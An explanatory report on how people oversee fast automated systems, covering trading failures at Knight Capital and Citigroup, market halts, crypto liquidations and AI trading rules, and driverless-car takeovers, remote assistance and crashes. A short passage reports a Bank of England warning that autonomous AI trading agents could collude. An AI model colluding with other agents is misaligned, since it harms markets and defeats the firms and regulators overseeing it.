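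Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. When reviewers are tested with planted errors, telling them straight after each test that the error was planted should reduce this loss of trust. The EDPS recommends such tests only where they do not harm operators' performance or affect real people.

None of this fully answers Green. The EDPS checklist is a voluntary self-assessment and sets no minimum detection rate, so an organisation could measure a rate of 30%, record it and keep using the system. Green would require the evidence before the system starts and let the public refuse it. The two positions still overlap, because both make human oversight something an organisation has to demonstrate.

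A good detection rate also doesn't show that an organisation should automate the decision. The Dutch regulator's draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), warns against tunnel vision on this point. A civil servant might once have discussed a family's finances at their home, but now both rely on an online form. Even a reviewer who checks the form perfectly will miss anything it doesn't cover.

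### Making more time

Whether a human can intervene depends partly on choices the organisation has already made. The bank with the ten-minute window could hold every first payment to a new recipient for an hour. That would leave ample time for its 12-minute response, though the delay would cause honest customers some annoyance. The bank could still send regular payments, such as rent, immediately.

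Reviewing decisions in batches helps when nobody needs an instant answer. An agency that collects a day's proposed benefit cuts and reviews them the next morning avoids the sudden queues that come with reviewing cases as they arrive. Its staff can also compare similar cases and may notice, for example, that 40 families on the list have the same childminder.

Filtering reduces the number of cases that people have to review. If a program refers 1% of 5,000 decisions a minute to staff, 25 people can give each one 30 seconds, and 250 people can give each one five minutes. But reviewers can only correct the errors that reach them. If the filter catches 60% of the errors and the reviewers recognise half of those, 70% of the errors still get through. Somebody should regularly check a sample of the cases the filter lets pass. Too many false alarms are also a problem because, as Bainbridge noted,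 a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators.

Reviewers also need to know how to use the time they have. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading all the tests themselves, which is thorough but saves no work. Some later looked for tests where the AI had awarded too few points and made a student fail. This takes much less time and focuses on the mistakes that hurt students most.

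Putting a system in a safe state can give a person almost unlimited time to intervene. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, which it isn't for an aircraft in flight. A pause is often enough. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) gives the example of a driver who sees small children approaching and pauses her car's automatic parking until they have passed. He suggests that such interventions should end automatically after a set time or event, so that nobody forgets to switch the system back. That is convenient for parking, but after a suspected fault it would be safer for the system to stay paused until a person restarts it.

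When failures develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. She thought nobody should build the plant if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Most automated decisions about people do not need to be so fast. A company that deactivates a driver's account in a second, or a lender that refuses a loan in two, has usually chosen that speed for convenience.

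## How is trading overseen when it is too fast for a human to approve?

A lender can usually take a day over a loan application without losing much, but a trading firm that took ten seconds over each order could lose money all day. Suppose the firm has offered to sell shares at $10.00, and news then raises their value to $10.05. Its software has to withdraw the offer before another firm's software accepts it. If an employee has to approve the withdrawal first, the firm will lose five cents on every share it offered. Singapore's framework was therefore right to call a human in the loop "unfeasible" in high-speed trading.

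People still choose the strategies, set limits on what the software may do, and can switch it off. Exchanges can pause trading and sometimes cancel trades afterwards.

### From signal to trade

An automated trade often involves two programs. The first decides what to buy or sell, perhaps because a price has moved or an AI model has found a pattern in the news. The second decides how to carry out the trade. A large order, called a parent order, would move the price if it reached the market all at once, so the second program splits it into many small child orders and spreads them over time and across exchanges.

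The fastest firms keep their computers in the same building as the exchange's. The table gives rough times for one of their orders, in microseconds (millionths of a second).

| Step | Microseconds |
|---|---|
| A new price travels from the exchange to the firm | 1–5 |
| The firm's software decides to trade | 1–10 |
| It checks the order against the firm's limits | about 1 |
| The order reaches the exchange, which matches it with another | 20–100 |
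| For comparison, a person sees a light and presses a button | 250,000 |

More than 2,000 such trades could follow one after another before a person had reacted to the first, let alone thought about it.

Most automated trading is slower than this. A program that sells a pension fund's shares over a day may send an order every few seconds, and a person can easily approve the parent order, the overall instruction to sell. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which governs how firms control algorithmic trading, exempts some programs from its testing rules if they only propose trades and people carry them out. But a firm that lets software place the smaller child orders no longer approves each trade.

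### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The American broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One morning its software bought and sold billions of dollars of shares by mistake, and Knight lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure to 2003.

That year Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg sent out child orders until a counter showed that it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it. The change did no harm as long as Power Peg stayed off.

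In the summer of 2012 Knight wrote new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. Knight began installing the code on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and no second technician checked the work. The flag then started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

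At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived.

When the market opened, orders that reached the eighth server triggered Power Peg. Without its counter, the program kept sending child orders for purchases and sales that Knight had already completed. Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account, but their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, raised no alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the large ones had come from.

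Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and Power Peg started on those as well. The orders stopped after about 45 minutes, at roughly 10:15. By then 212 small customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back.

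Staff had almost an hour and a half to fix the server before the market opened. Having a clerk approve the customers' orders would not have helped, because the error arose later, when the software turned them into child orders. The clerk could have read all 212 customer orders in a morning and would rightly have approved every one.

### What a faster stop was worth

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. At that rate, a stop after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

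Losses may not grow evenly, though. If eight faulty servers traded eight times as fast as one, and the technicians spread the fault after 20 minutes, then only 9% of the trading happened in those 20 minutes. Disconnecting the system then, instead of trying to repair it, would have avoided the other 91%. Large positions are also disproportionately expensive to get rid of. If selling twice as many shares pushes the price down twice as far, the loss is four times as large, so stopping when the position is half the size avoids three quarters of the loss. For both reasons, the average probably understates what an early stop would have saved.

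Software could have stopped the trading much sooner than staff. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted positions were building up. At their average growth of about $2.5 million a second, the positions would have passed the limit in under a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

### Controls that replace approval

The main controls differ in who sets them and how fast they act.

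| Control | Who sets it | What triggers it | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-set limit on orders | Trading firm or its broker | An order that is too large, too far from the market price, or would exceed a total limit | Before the order leaves the firm |
| Testing | Trading firm | New software or a substantial update | Before the software trades |
| Real-time alert | Trading firm | Signs of disorderly trading | Within five seconds under EU rules, plus the time staff take to respond |
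| Kill function | Trading firm | Usually a decision by staff | Immediately, once somebody uses it |
| Pause in one US stock | Exchanges, under a plan the SEC approved | A price stuck at the edge of its permitted range | After 15 seconds |
| Halt of the whole US stock market | Exchanges, under rules the SEC approved | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 index in a day | As soon as the index reaches the threshold |

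Limits on orders were already compulsory when Knight failed. The SEC's *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. A broker's systems must block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a pre-set credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

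Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, which can't reveal a missing control. They hadn't asked what would happen if the order router itself malfunctioned. The chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" in place to comply, and he didn't notice the mistake. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

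The EU regulation requires similar limits, and a throttle that disables a trading program after it has run a set number of times. The program stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. The throttle doesn't depend on the firm diagnosing the fault, which was the step that took Knight so long.

Firms must test their software away from the live market and set cautious limits before deploying it. Every year they must also check that their systems can cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. Testing would probably not have prevented Knight's failure, because the new code worked on all seven servers that had it. A second technician checking the deployment against a list of all eight servers could have found the one without the new code.

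Both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor the trading, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. At its average rate, Knight made about 7,400 trades and lost about $850,000 in five seconds. That loss would have been tolerable if somebody had acted as soon as an alert appeared.

The kill function lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders at exchanges, but it cannot reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have owned a large portfolio by accident, which could have lost value while staff decided what to do with it. A halted trading program is therefore less safe than a stopped car, so the EU regulation requires firms to plan how they will manage positions and outstanding orders after a shutdown.

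### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup's London trading firm had many of these controls on 2 May 2022. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes how a trader got past them.

The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but at 8:54 typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value, but a data feed was down and the software had multiplied the quantity by minus one instead of by the price. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected to see.

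At 8:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and these removed $248 billion of the basket. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of them without reading the whole list. A second box showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

So a human had approved the sale twice. Nothing had reached the market yet, so there was plenty of time to cancel it, and human approval was feasible. This resembles automation bias, except that the software also showed the evidence against the number the trader trusted.

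An execution program began selling the shares in small pieces. Within six seconds, 284 alerts about unusually large orders reached a monitoring screen. The team that usually watched the screen was on leave, and the desk covering for that team did not react to the alerts. When European share prices fell, the covering desk phoned colleagues and read newswires to find out why. A second monitoring team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after it ended.

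The trader found the error first, because a separate risk system showed a large and growing bet against European shares instead of a bet in their favour. The trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30, after 14 minutes of trading. Automatic controls had meanwhile suspended orders worth $163 billion. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million, and one broad European index had briefly dropped by about 4%.

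A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the order before any of it reached the market. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced such a limit in 2013, and it stood at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. London had a hard limit of $2 billion for each stock, but this was more than 30 times the total the trader meant to sell. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the safety of large British financial firms, and its *Final Notice* (2024) says the PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

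Even the $4 billion limit has to be high enough to allow the largest genuine trade. A basket of $1.4 billion entered by mistake would have been 24 times the intended size and still within the limit. Citigroup later cut its limit for each stock to $250 million and began blocking orders that were large compared with a stock's usual trading volume, which should catch more of the smaller mistakes. Warnings remain useful for the rest, provided people cannot dismiss hundreds of them with one click.

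### The flash crash and trading halts

Limits inside one firm can't stop a price collapse that many firms cause together. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. According to a joint report by the two American market regulators, an investment fund's program had begun selling $4.1 billion of stock index futures at 2:32 that afternoon. Its sales were set to equal 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of the price. Other firms' software bought the futures and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

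At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the futures for five seconds, without a person deciding to do so. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover. The pause apparently gave other programs time to stop reacting to one another's sales, though it was hardly long enough for anyone to work out what was wrong.

Individual shares did worse because many firms' trading programs had shut down when prices passed the firms' own safety limits. That was prudent for each firm, but it left few buyers. For some sell orders, the only bids left were one-cent placeholders that nobody had expected to be filled, and some buy orders went through at $100,000 a share.

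Exchanges responded with trading pauses for single stocks, and from 2013 with a permitted price range around each stock's average price over the last five minutes. For large companies, the range is 5% either way through most of the day. Software blocks trades outside the range, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. A fall of 7% or 13% in the whole market normally halts all trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

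In Europe, each exchange sets its own thresholds for halting trading. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), exchanges publish their policies for managing volatility but need not disclose the exact thresholds. Keeping them secret makes it harder for traders to push a price just far enough to cause a halt, but also harder for honest investors to anticipate one.

The pauses that existed in 2012 did not cover the first 15 minutes of trading, when Knight's trouble began. Even today's version might have missed much of it. According to the SEC, in 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight made up more than a fifth of the trading and the price moved by more than 5%. A control that depends on price movements won't stop a firm from losing a great deal at fairly normal prices.

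Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 stocks and funds. Traders then struggled to value funds that held paused stocks, so some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

### Which trades an exchange will cancel

An exchange can undo a trade by returning the shares to the seller and the money to the buyer. After the flash crash, American exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., just before the worst of the crash. For a share that was trading at $40 at 2:40, the cutoff was $16. An investor who sold at $15.90 got the share back, but one who sold at $16.10 lost almost $24 and had no remedy.

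The exchanges had picked the 60% threshold after the event, so nobody trading that afternoon could have known which trades would stand. They adopted fixed thresholds later that year. For events affecting fewer than five stocks, they could cancel trades that were at least 3%, 5% or 10% away from the previous price, with smaller percentages for more expensive shares. The threshold was 10% for events affecting five to 19 stocks, and 30% for those affecting 20 or more.

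Knight's error affected 154 stocks, so the 30% threshold applied and the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of them. Knight reportedly asked for more cancellations, but the regulators kept to the rule. The firm survived the following week only because other companies invested $400 million, and it merged with a competitor the next year. If the same fault had affected only four stocks, the exchanges might have cancelled a larger share of Knight's trades.

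One reason to give less help with a bigger mistake is that cancelling a trade takes something away from the person on the other side. For example, a trader might have bought 1,000 shares at $15 during the flash crash and sold them at $38 a few minutes later, for a profit of $23,000. If the exchange then cancelled the purchase because $15 was too far from $40, but let the sale stand, he would have sold 1,000 shares that he didn't own. If he had to buy them at $40, he would lose $2,000, although he had made no mistake and his buying had helped to stop the fall.

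If traders expect purchases made in a crash to be cancelled, they will hesitate to buy in the next one, when the market needs buyers most. Rules for cancelling trades therefore have to be narrow and predictable, and a firm can't count on having its trades reversed. Since 2022, American exchanges have mostly stopped cancelling trades made within the permitted price range during normal hours. They now rely more on blocking trades at extreme prices before they happen, which doesn't harm anyone who has already acted on the price.

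### 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges have no common rules on halts or cancellations. Many let customers borrow most of the value of what they buy. A customer with $10,000 can hold $100,000 of bitcoin, so a 10% fall in the price wipes out her money. The exchange's software sells her position shortly before that point, without human approval, so that she does not owe more than she has. This is also a pre-set limit, and it protects the exchange and its other customers.

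On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices dropped sharply. Forced sales pushed prices down further, which triggered more forced sales. The data firm CoinGlass counted over $19 billion of positions from about 1.6 million traders liquidated within 24 hours. When some traders' losses exceeded their collateral, several exchanges also closed other customers' profitable positions to cover the gap.

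Prices partly recovered, but customers whose bitcoin the software had sold did not get it back. There was usually no error to correct, because they had agreed to these terms. One case on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, was closer to an error. A digital token meant to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents there while staying near a dollar elsewhere, and the software closed out the positions of customers who had used the token as collateral. Binance paid about $283 million to customers affected by this and similar price gaps.

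Compensation has an advantage over cancellation because it leaves the trades standing and takes nothing from whoever bought the bitcoin. But Binance decided for itself who qualified for it and how much they had lost, whereas customers of an American stock exchange know in advance which trades it will cancel.

The liquidations also show that an automatic limit can act too quickly. Stockbrokers often give customers time to add money before selling their shares, though their contracts usually allow them to sell sooner. Even a few minutes' pause would have let some crypto customers add money, though those who did not might have fallen deeper into debt.

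### AI traders and the rules in 2026

Supervisors have recently concentrated on whether traders can bypass firms' limits. In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, published a briefing to make national supervision more consistent. It is not binding, but it describes what supervisors should expect. The full text, which the Dutch markets regulator AFM has put online, treats hard blocks as mandatory. A limit that a trader can override does not count as a hard block, and traders must not get round a block by splitting the order into smaller ones.

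Two of its other recommendations would have helped at Citigroup and at Knight. The first is that traders should have to do something active to override a soft block, such as retyping the order's details. That would have given the Citigroup trader another chance to notice which field the size was in. The second is that firms should compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, to catch a program stuck in a loop, as Knight's Power Peg was.

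British firms seem to have learned some of this. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Many applied the checks on an internal server, so an order that breached them could not leave the firm. But some firms tested their software against too few market conditions, and some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator required formal attestations from two of the firms to make sure they improved. The sample was small, and the review relied largely on the firms' own assessments and documents.

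AI makes it harder to predict what a trading program will do, but a limit on order size works the same way whether a neural network or a simple formula produced the order, so nobody has to understand the model to enforce the limit. Setting the limit is harder. ESMA tells firms to consider the full range of signals that an AI model might produce, and warns that many small adjustments to a model can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. AI trading does not currently count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so the Act's human oversight duties don't apply to it, and oversight depends mostly on the older trading rules.

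Those rules mostly address one firm at a time. If 40 firms use similar AI models and each sells $100 million of shares in the same minute, together they sell about as much as the fund in the flash crash sold in 20 minutes, yet each may be within its limits. Legal Theory Blog's *Booth on the Algorithmic Crowd* (2026) summarises an argument by Lincoln Booth of the University of Oxford that UK and EU law already covers much of this problem. Firms have duties about market effects they can foresee, and exchanges can respond once the effects appear. Booth thinks the law does not clearly cover a crowd of systems that nobody could have identified in advance.

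Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said in October that AI had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that autonomous trading agents could also collude, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). The Bank has been exploring kill switches for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026).

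A kill switch for many firms at once would need careful design because it would remove buyers as well as sellers. Firms' separate shutdowns had much the same effect in 2010, when sell orders kept arriving and almost nobody was buying. The five-second pause in Chicago stopped both sides together and left their positions unchanged. One episode can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, but it suggests that whoever controls such a switch should usually pause the whole market briefly before removing particular traders.

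## Who can intervene when a driverless vehicle makes a mistake?

Singapore's framework called a human in the loop "impractical" for driverless vehicles, which is hard to dispute, since the software adjusts the steering and speed many times a second. A person can still supervise from the driver's seat, take over on request, or help from an office in another state, but how much they can help depends largely on how many seconds they have. A car that drives on for five seconds with nobody watching can kill someone, and one that stops for five seconds may block a junction, whereas an exchange can pause trading for that long and everyone still owns the same shares.

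### Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automated driving into levels according to what the software does and what it leaves to a person.

| SAE level | What the software does | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Watch the road all the time and intervene without any warning |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Drives and watches the road, in certain conditions | Take over on request, and may do something else until then |
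| 4 (high automation) | Drives within a restricted area or set of conditions, and stops safely by itself if it cannot continue | Nothing, and there may be nobody on board |

A Level 2 driver is a human over the loop. A Level 3 driver becomes one only after the car requests help. At Level 4, nobody can override a driving decision as the car carries it out, although remote staff may be able to help once the car has stopped.

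The levels describe how engineers designed the car, not how people behave in it. A driver who reads his phone in a Level 2 car is treating it like a Level 3 car, but it may not warn him when he needs to take over.

### Taking over at 50 km/h

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. Each experiment measured how long drivers took to first brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a hazard. The average was 2.72 seconds. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels about 38 metres, and it needs roughly another 14 metres to stop if the driver then brakes hard.

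| Time | Seconds | Metres travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest average in any experiment | 0.69 | 10 |
| Average of all experiments | 2.72 | 38 |
| Average for drivers holding a device | 3.61 | 50 |
| Minimum wait in UN Regulation 157 | 10 | 139 |
| Slowest average in any experiment | 19.79 | 275 |

The slowest average comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. People generally take over faster when they have less time, so a quick takeover may mean only that the situation was dangerous. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with three seconds' warning took over in 1.14 seconds on average, and those with seven seconds' warning took 3.04.

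Takeover time also depends on what the driver was doing beforehand. When the same experiment tested people with and without a device in their hands, holding one added an average of 1.33 seconds, or 18 metres at 50 km/h. Looking at something other than the road added a little, while listening to something or thinking hard made no clear difference. A later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, likewise separates tasks that occupy the eyes, ears, hands and mind. A carmaker that wants to let drivers watch films would do better to show them on a fixed screen than on a handheld tablet.

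Real drivers are probably slower to take over than these averages suggest. People took over about a second faster the second time they encountered a situation, and most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, whereas the owner of a Level 3 car may go months without a request to take over. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded at all. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that crashes come from the slowest drivers, so they decline to say how much warning would be safe.

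Drivers can also react faster than they can understand the situation. Pressing a brake pedal takes one movement, but a driver who has to choose between braking and changing lanes needs to know what is ahead, what is behind and how fast it is coming. Drivers with enough time check their mirrors and adjust their position before they take over, but some of those with too little time brake or steer violently. Liang (2025) describes the same trade-off, with longer warnings making takeovers slower but better. In one simulator experiment at the University of Leeds, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over to steer steadily again.

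Earlier reviews concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over and that ten is probably enough. UN Regulation 157, which the EU and Japan use to approve Level 3 systems for motorways, fits this quite well. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the software must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins an automatic stop. It must also brake or swerve on its own if a collision is imminent.

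So a Level 3 driver is a reasonable backup for events the software can predict, such as the end of the motorway. She can do almost nothing if a child runs into the road, because nobody can give her ten seconds' notice.

### Tempe, Arizona, 18 March 2018

Uber was testing a car whose software did all the driving on a mapped route. The software was unfinished, so an employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At about 10 p.m. the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the six seconds before impact.

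| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Places her partly in the car's path and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
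| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

The software tracked Herzberg for over five seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as an object that was standing still or moving along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

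When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away and could have stopped in about 21, not counting the time brakes take to reach full force. But the software delayed braking for a second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to deal with the emergency during that second, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. Even after the delay, the software did not brake hard, because Uber allowed hard braking only when it could prevent a collision, not just to make one less severe.

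The car also came with Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies thought that the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on and its sensors working perfectly. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it left Volvo's braking on.

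The operator had enough time to brake. The car was 107 metres away when its radar first detected Herzberg, and nothing blocked the operator's view. A driver who took the average 2.72 seconds to react would have travelled 54 metres before braking and needed about 22 more to stop, with some 30 metres to spare. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

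But the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She had already completed this route 73 times with the software driving, so Bainbridge's warning about how long people can watch an uneventful display applies well to her. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It checked videos of its operators only occasionally, yet caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule in less than a year. Uber should have concluded that its main protection against a software error was unreliable.

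The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety culture among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She only partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, because she broke a clear rule that would have been easy to follow. But she was the only person punished for a crash that the car's factory braking system would probably have prevented if it had been active.

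### What takes the driver's place

Companies that run cars with no driver on board first restrict where the cars can go. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, keeps its cars to areas and conditions for which it has prepared the software. This is a pre-set limit, like a trading firm's maximum order size. If the software cannot continue, the car is supposed to put itself into a safe state, typically by pulling over. Staff in a remote office can then help it carry on.

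Most of these staff give advice and do not drive. An agent looks at the car's camera images and answers a question, for example whether a road is closed. The car's software determines how to use the answer and can reject it. A remote driver steers and brakes the car over a mobile network. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which of these they do, and *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) summarises their answers. The table adds details from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) and the truck company Aurora's letter to him (2026).

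| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Usual delay in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, though some can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph | 150 milliseconds from US offices, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 milliseconds |
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph prompt outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

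Delay is a serious problem for remote driving. The driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and her commands take another moment to reach the car. With a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction, a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres during the round trip, not counting her reaction time. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it travels a little over two metres. Markey's office cites research suggesting that even a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.

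Network delay matters much less when staff are advising a car that has stopped. Markey's office objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines partly because their connection is slower, but an extra tenth of a second is trivial when an agent needs several seconds to study the picture. The wait for an agent to become free can be far longer. The report's other objection, that Waymo's overseas staff need only a local driving licence, is more reasonable because these staff answer questions about American traffic rules.

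Vehicles also have to be able to manage without remote help. Aurora told Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Several other companies described a similar response to a lost connection. Markey's office points out that this assumes the vehicle can reach a safe place without the advice it requested.

### Forty-three cars for each agent

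In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents only answer requests for help, so they don't each have to watch 43 cars. If a request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute, enough to help each car about once every 21 minutes.

Nobody outside the companies knows how close they come to that limit. All seven refused to tell Markey how often remote staff intervene. May Mobility said the numbers could mislead people because the companies measure interventions differently. Defining the measure would be a better response to that problem than publishing nothing. A regulator could use the rate to work out how many cars would be stranded if the staff or the network became unavailable.

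A remote agent can also introduce an error. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop signs out. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

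The car stopped correctly and passed the bus only after checking with a human agent. Every company had assured Markey that its software would reject dangerous advice, but this software had requested help because its own assessment was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus, which suggests that people are not especially reliable at this task, whether they are in the car or working remotely.

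Waymo could reduce such errors by requiring stronger evidence that the signals are off than that they are on. An agent who wrongly says they are on delays the car by a minute, but one who wrongly says they are off lets the car move, which could kill a child. It would be sensible to ask a second agent to confirm that the signals are off, or to have the car wait until its own cameras no longer show the lights. Both would cause some unnecessary waiting.

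### Pulling over with someone underneath

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human driver fled. The robotaxi hit the woman and stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then began pulling over to clear the lane and dragged her 20 feet.

Pulling over was the worst option available here, although it is right after many minor collisions because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. A driver would have got out and looked, but the software had only sensor data and misclassified what had happened.

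A human in the loop would have been feasible at this point because the car had stopped and did not need to move again within seconds to protect the woman. A company could require its cars to stay where they are after any possible collision with a person until an agent has looked at the cameras or spoken to somebody at the scene. Human approval is impractical for braking, but it can be practical before the car moves again. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a crash.

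Cruise also lost its permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) after allegations that it had stopped a video of the crash before the part that showed the dragging, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators. General Motors later closed the robotaxi service.

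### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the software sometimes sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that the agents fell behind.

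More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve the cars in person. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters, including those at the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

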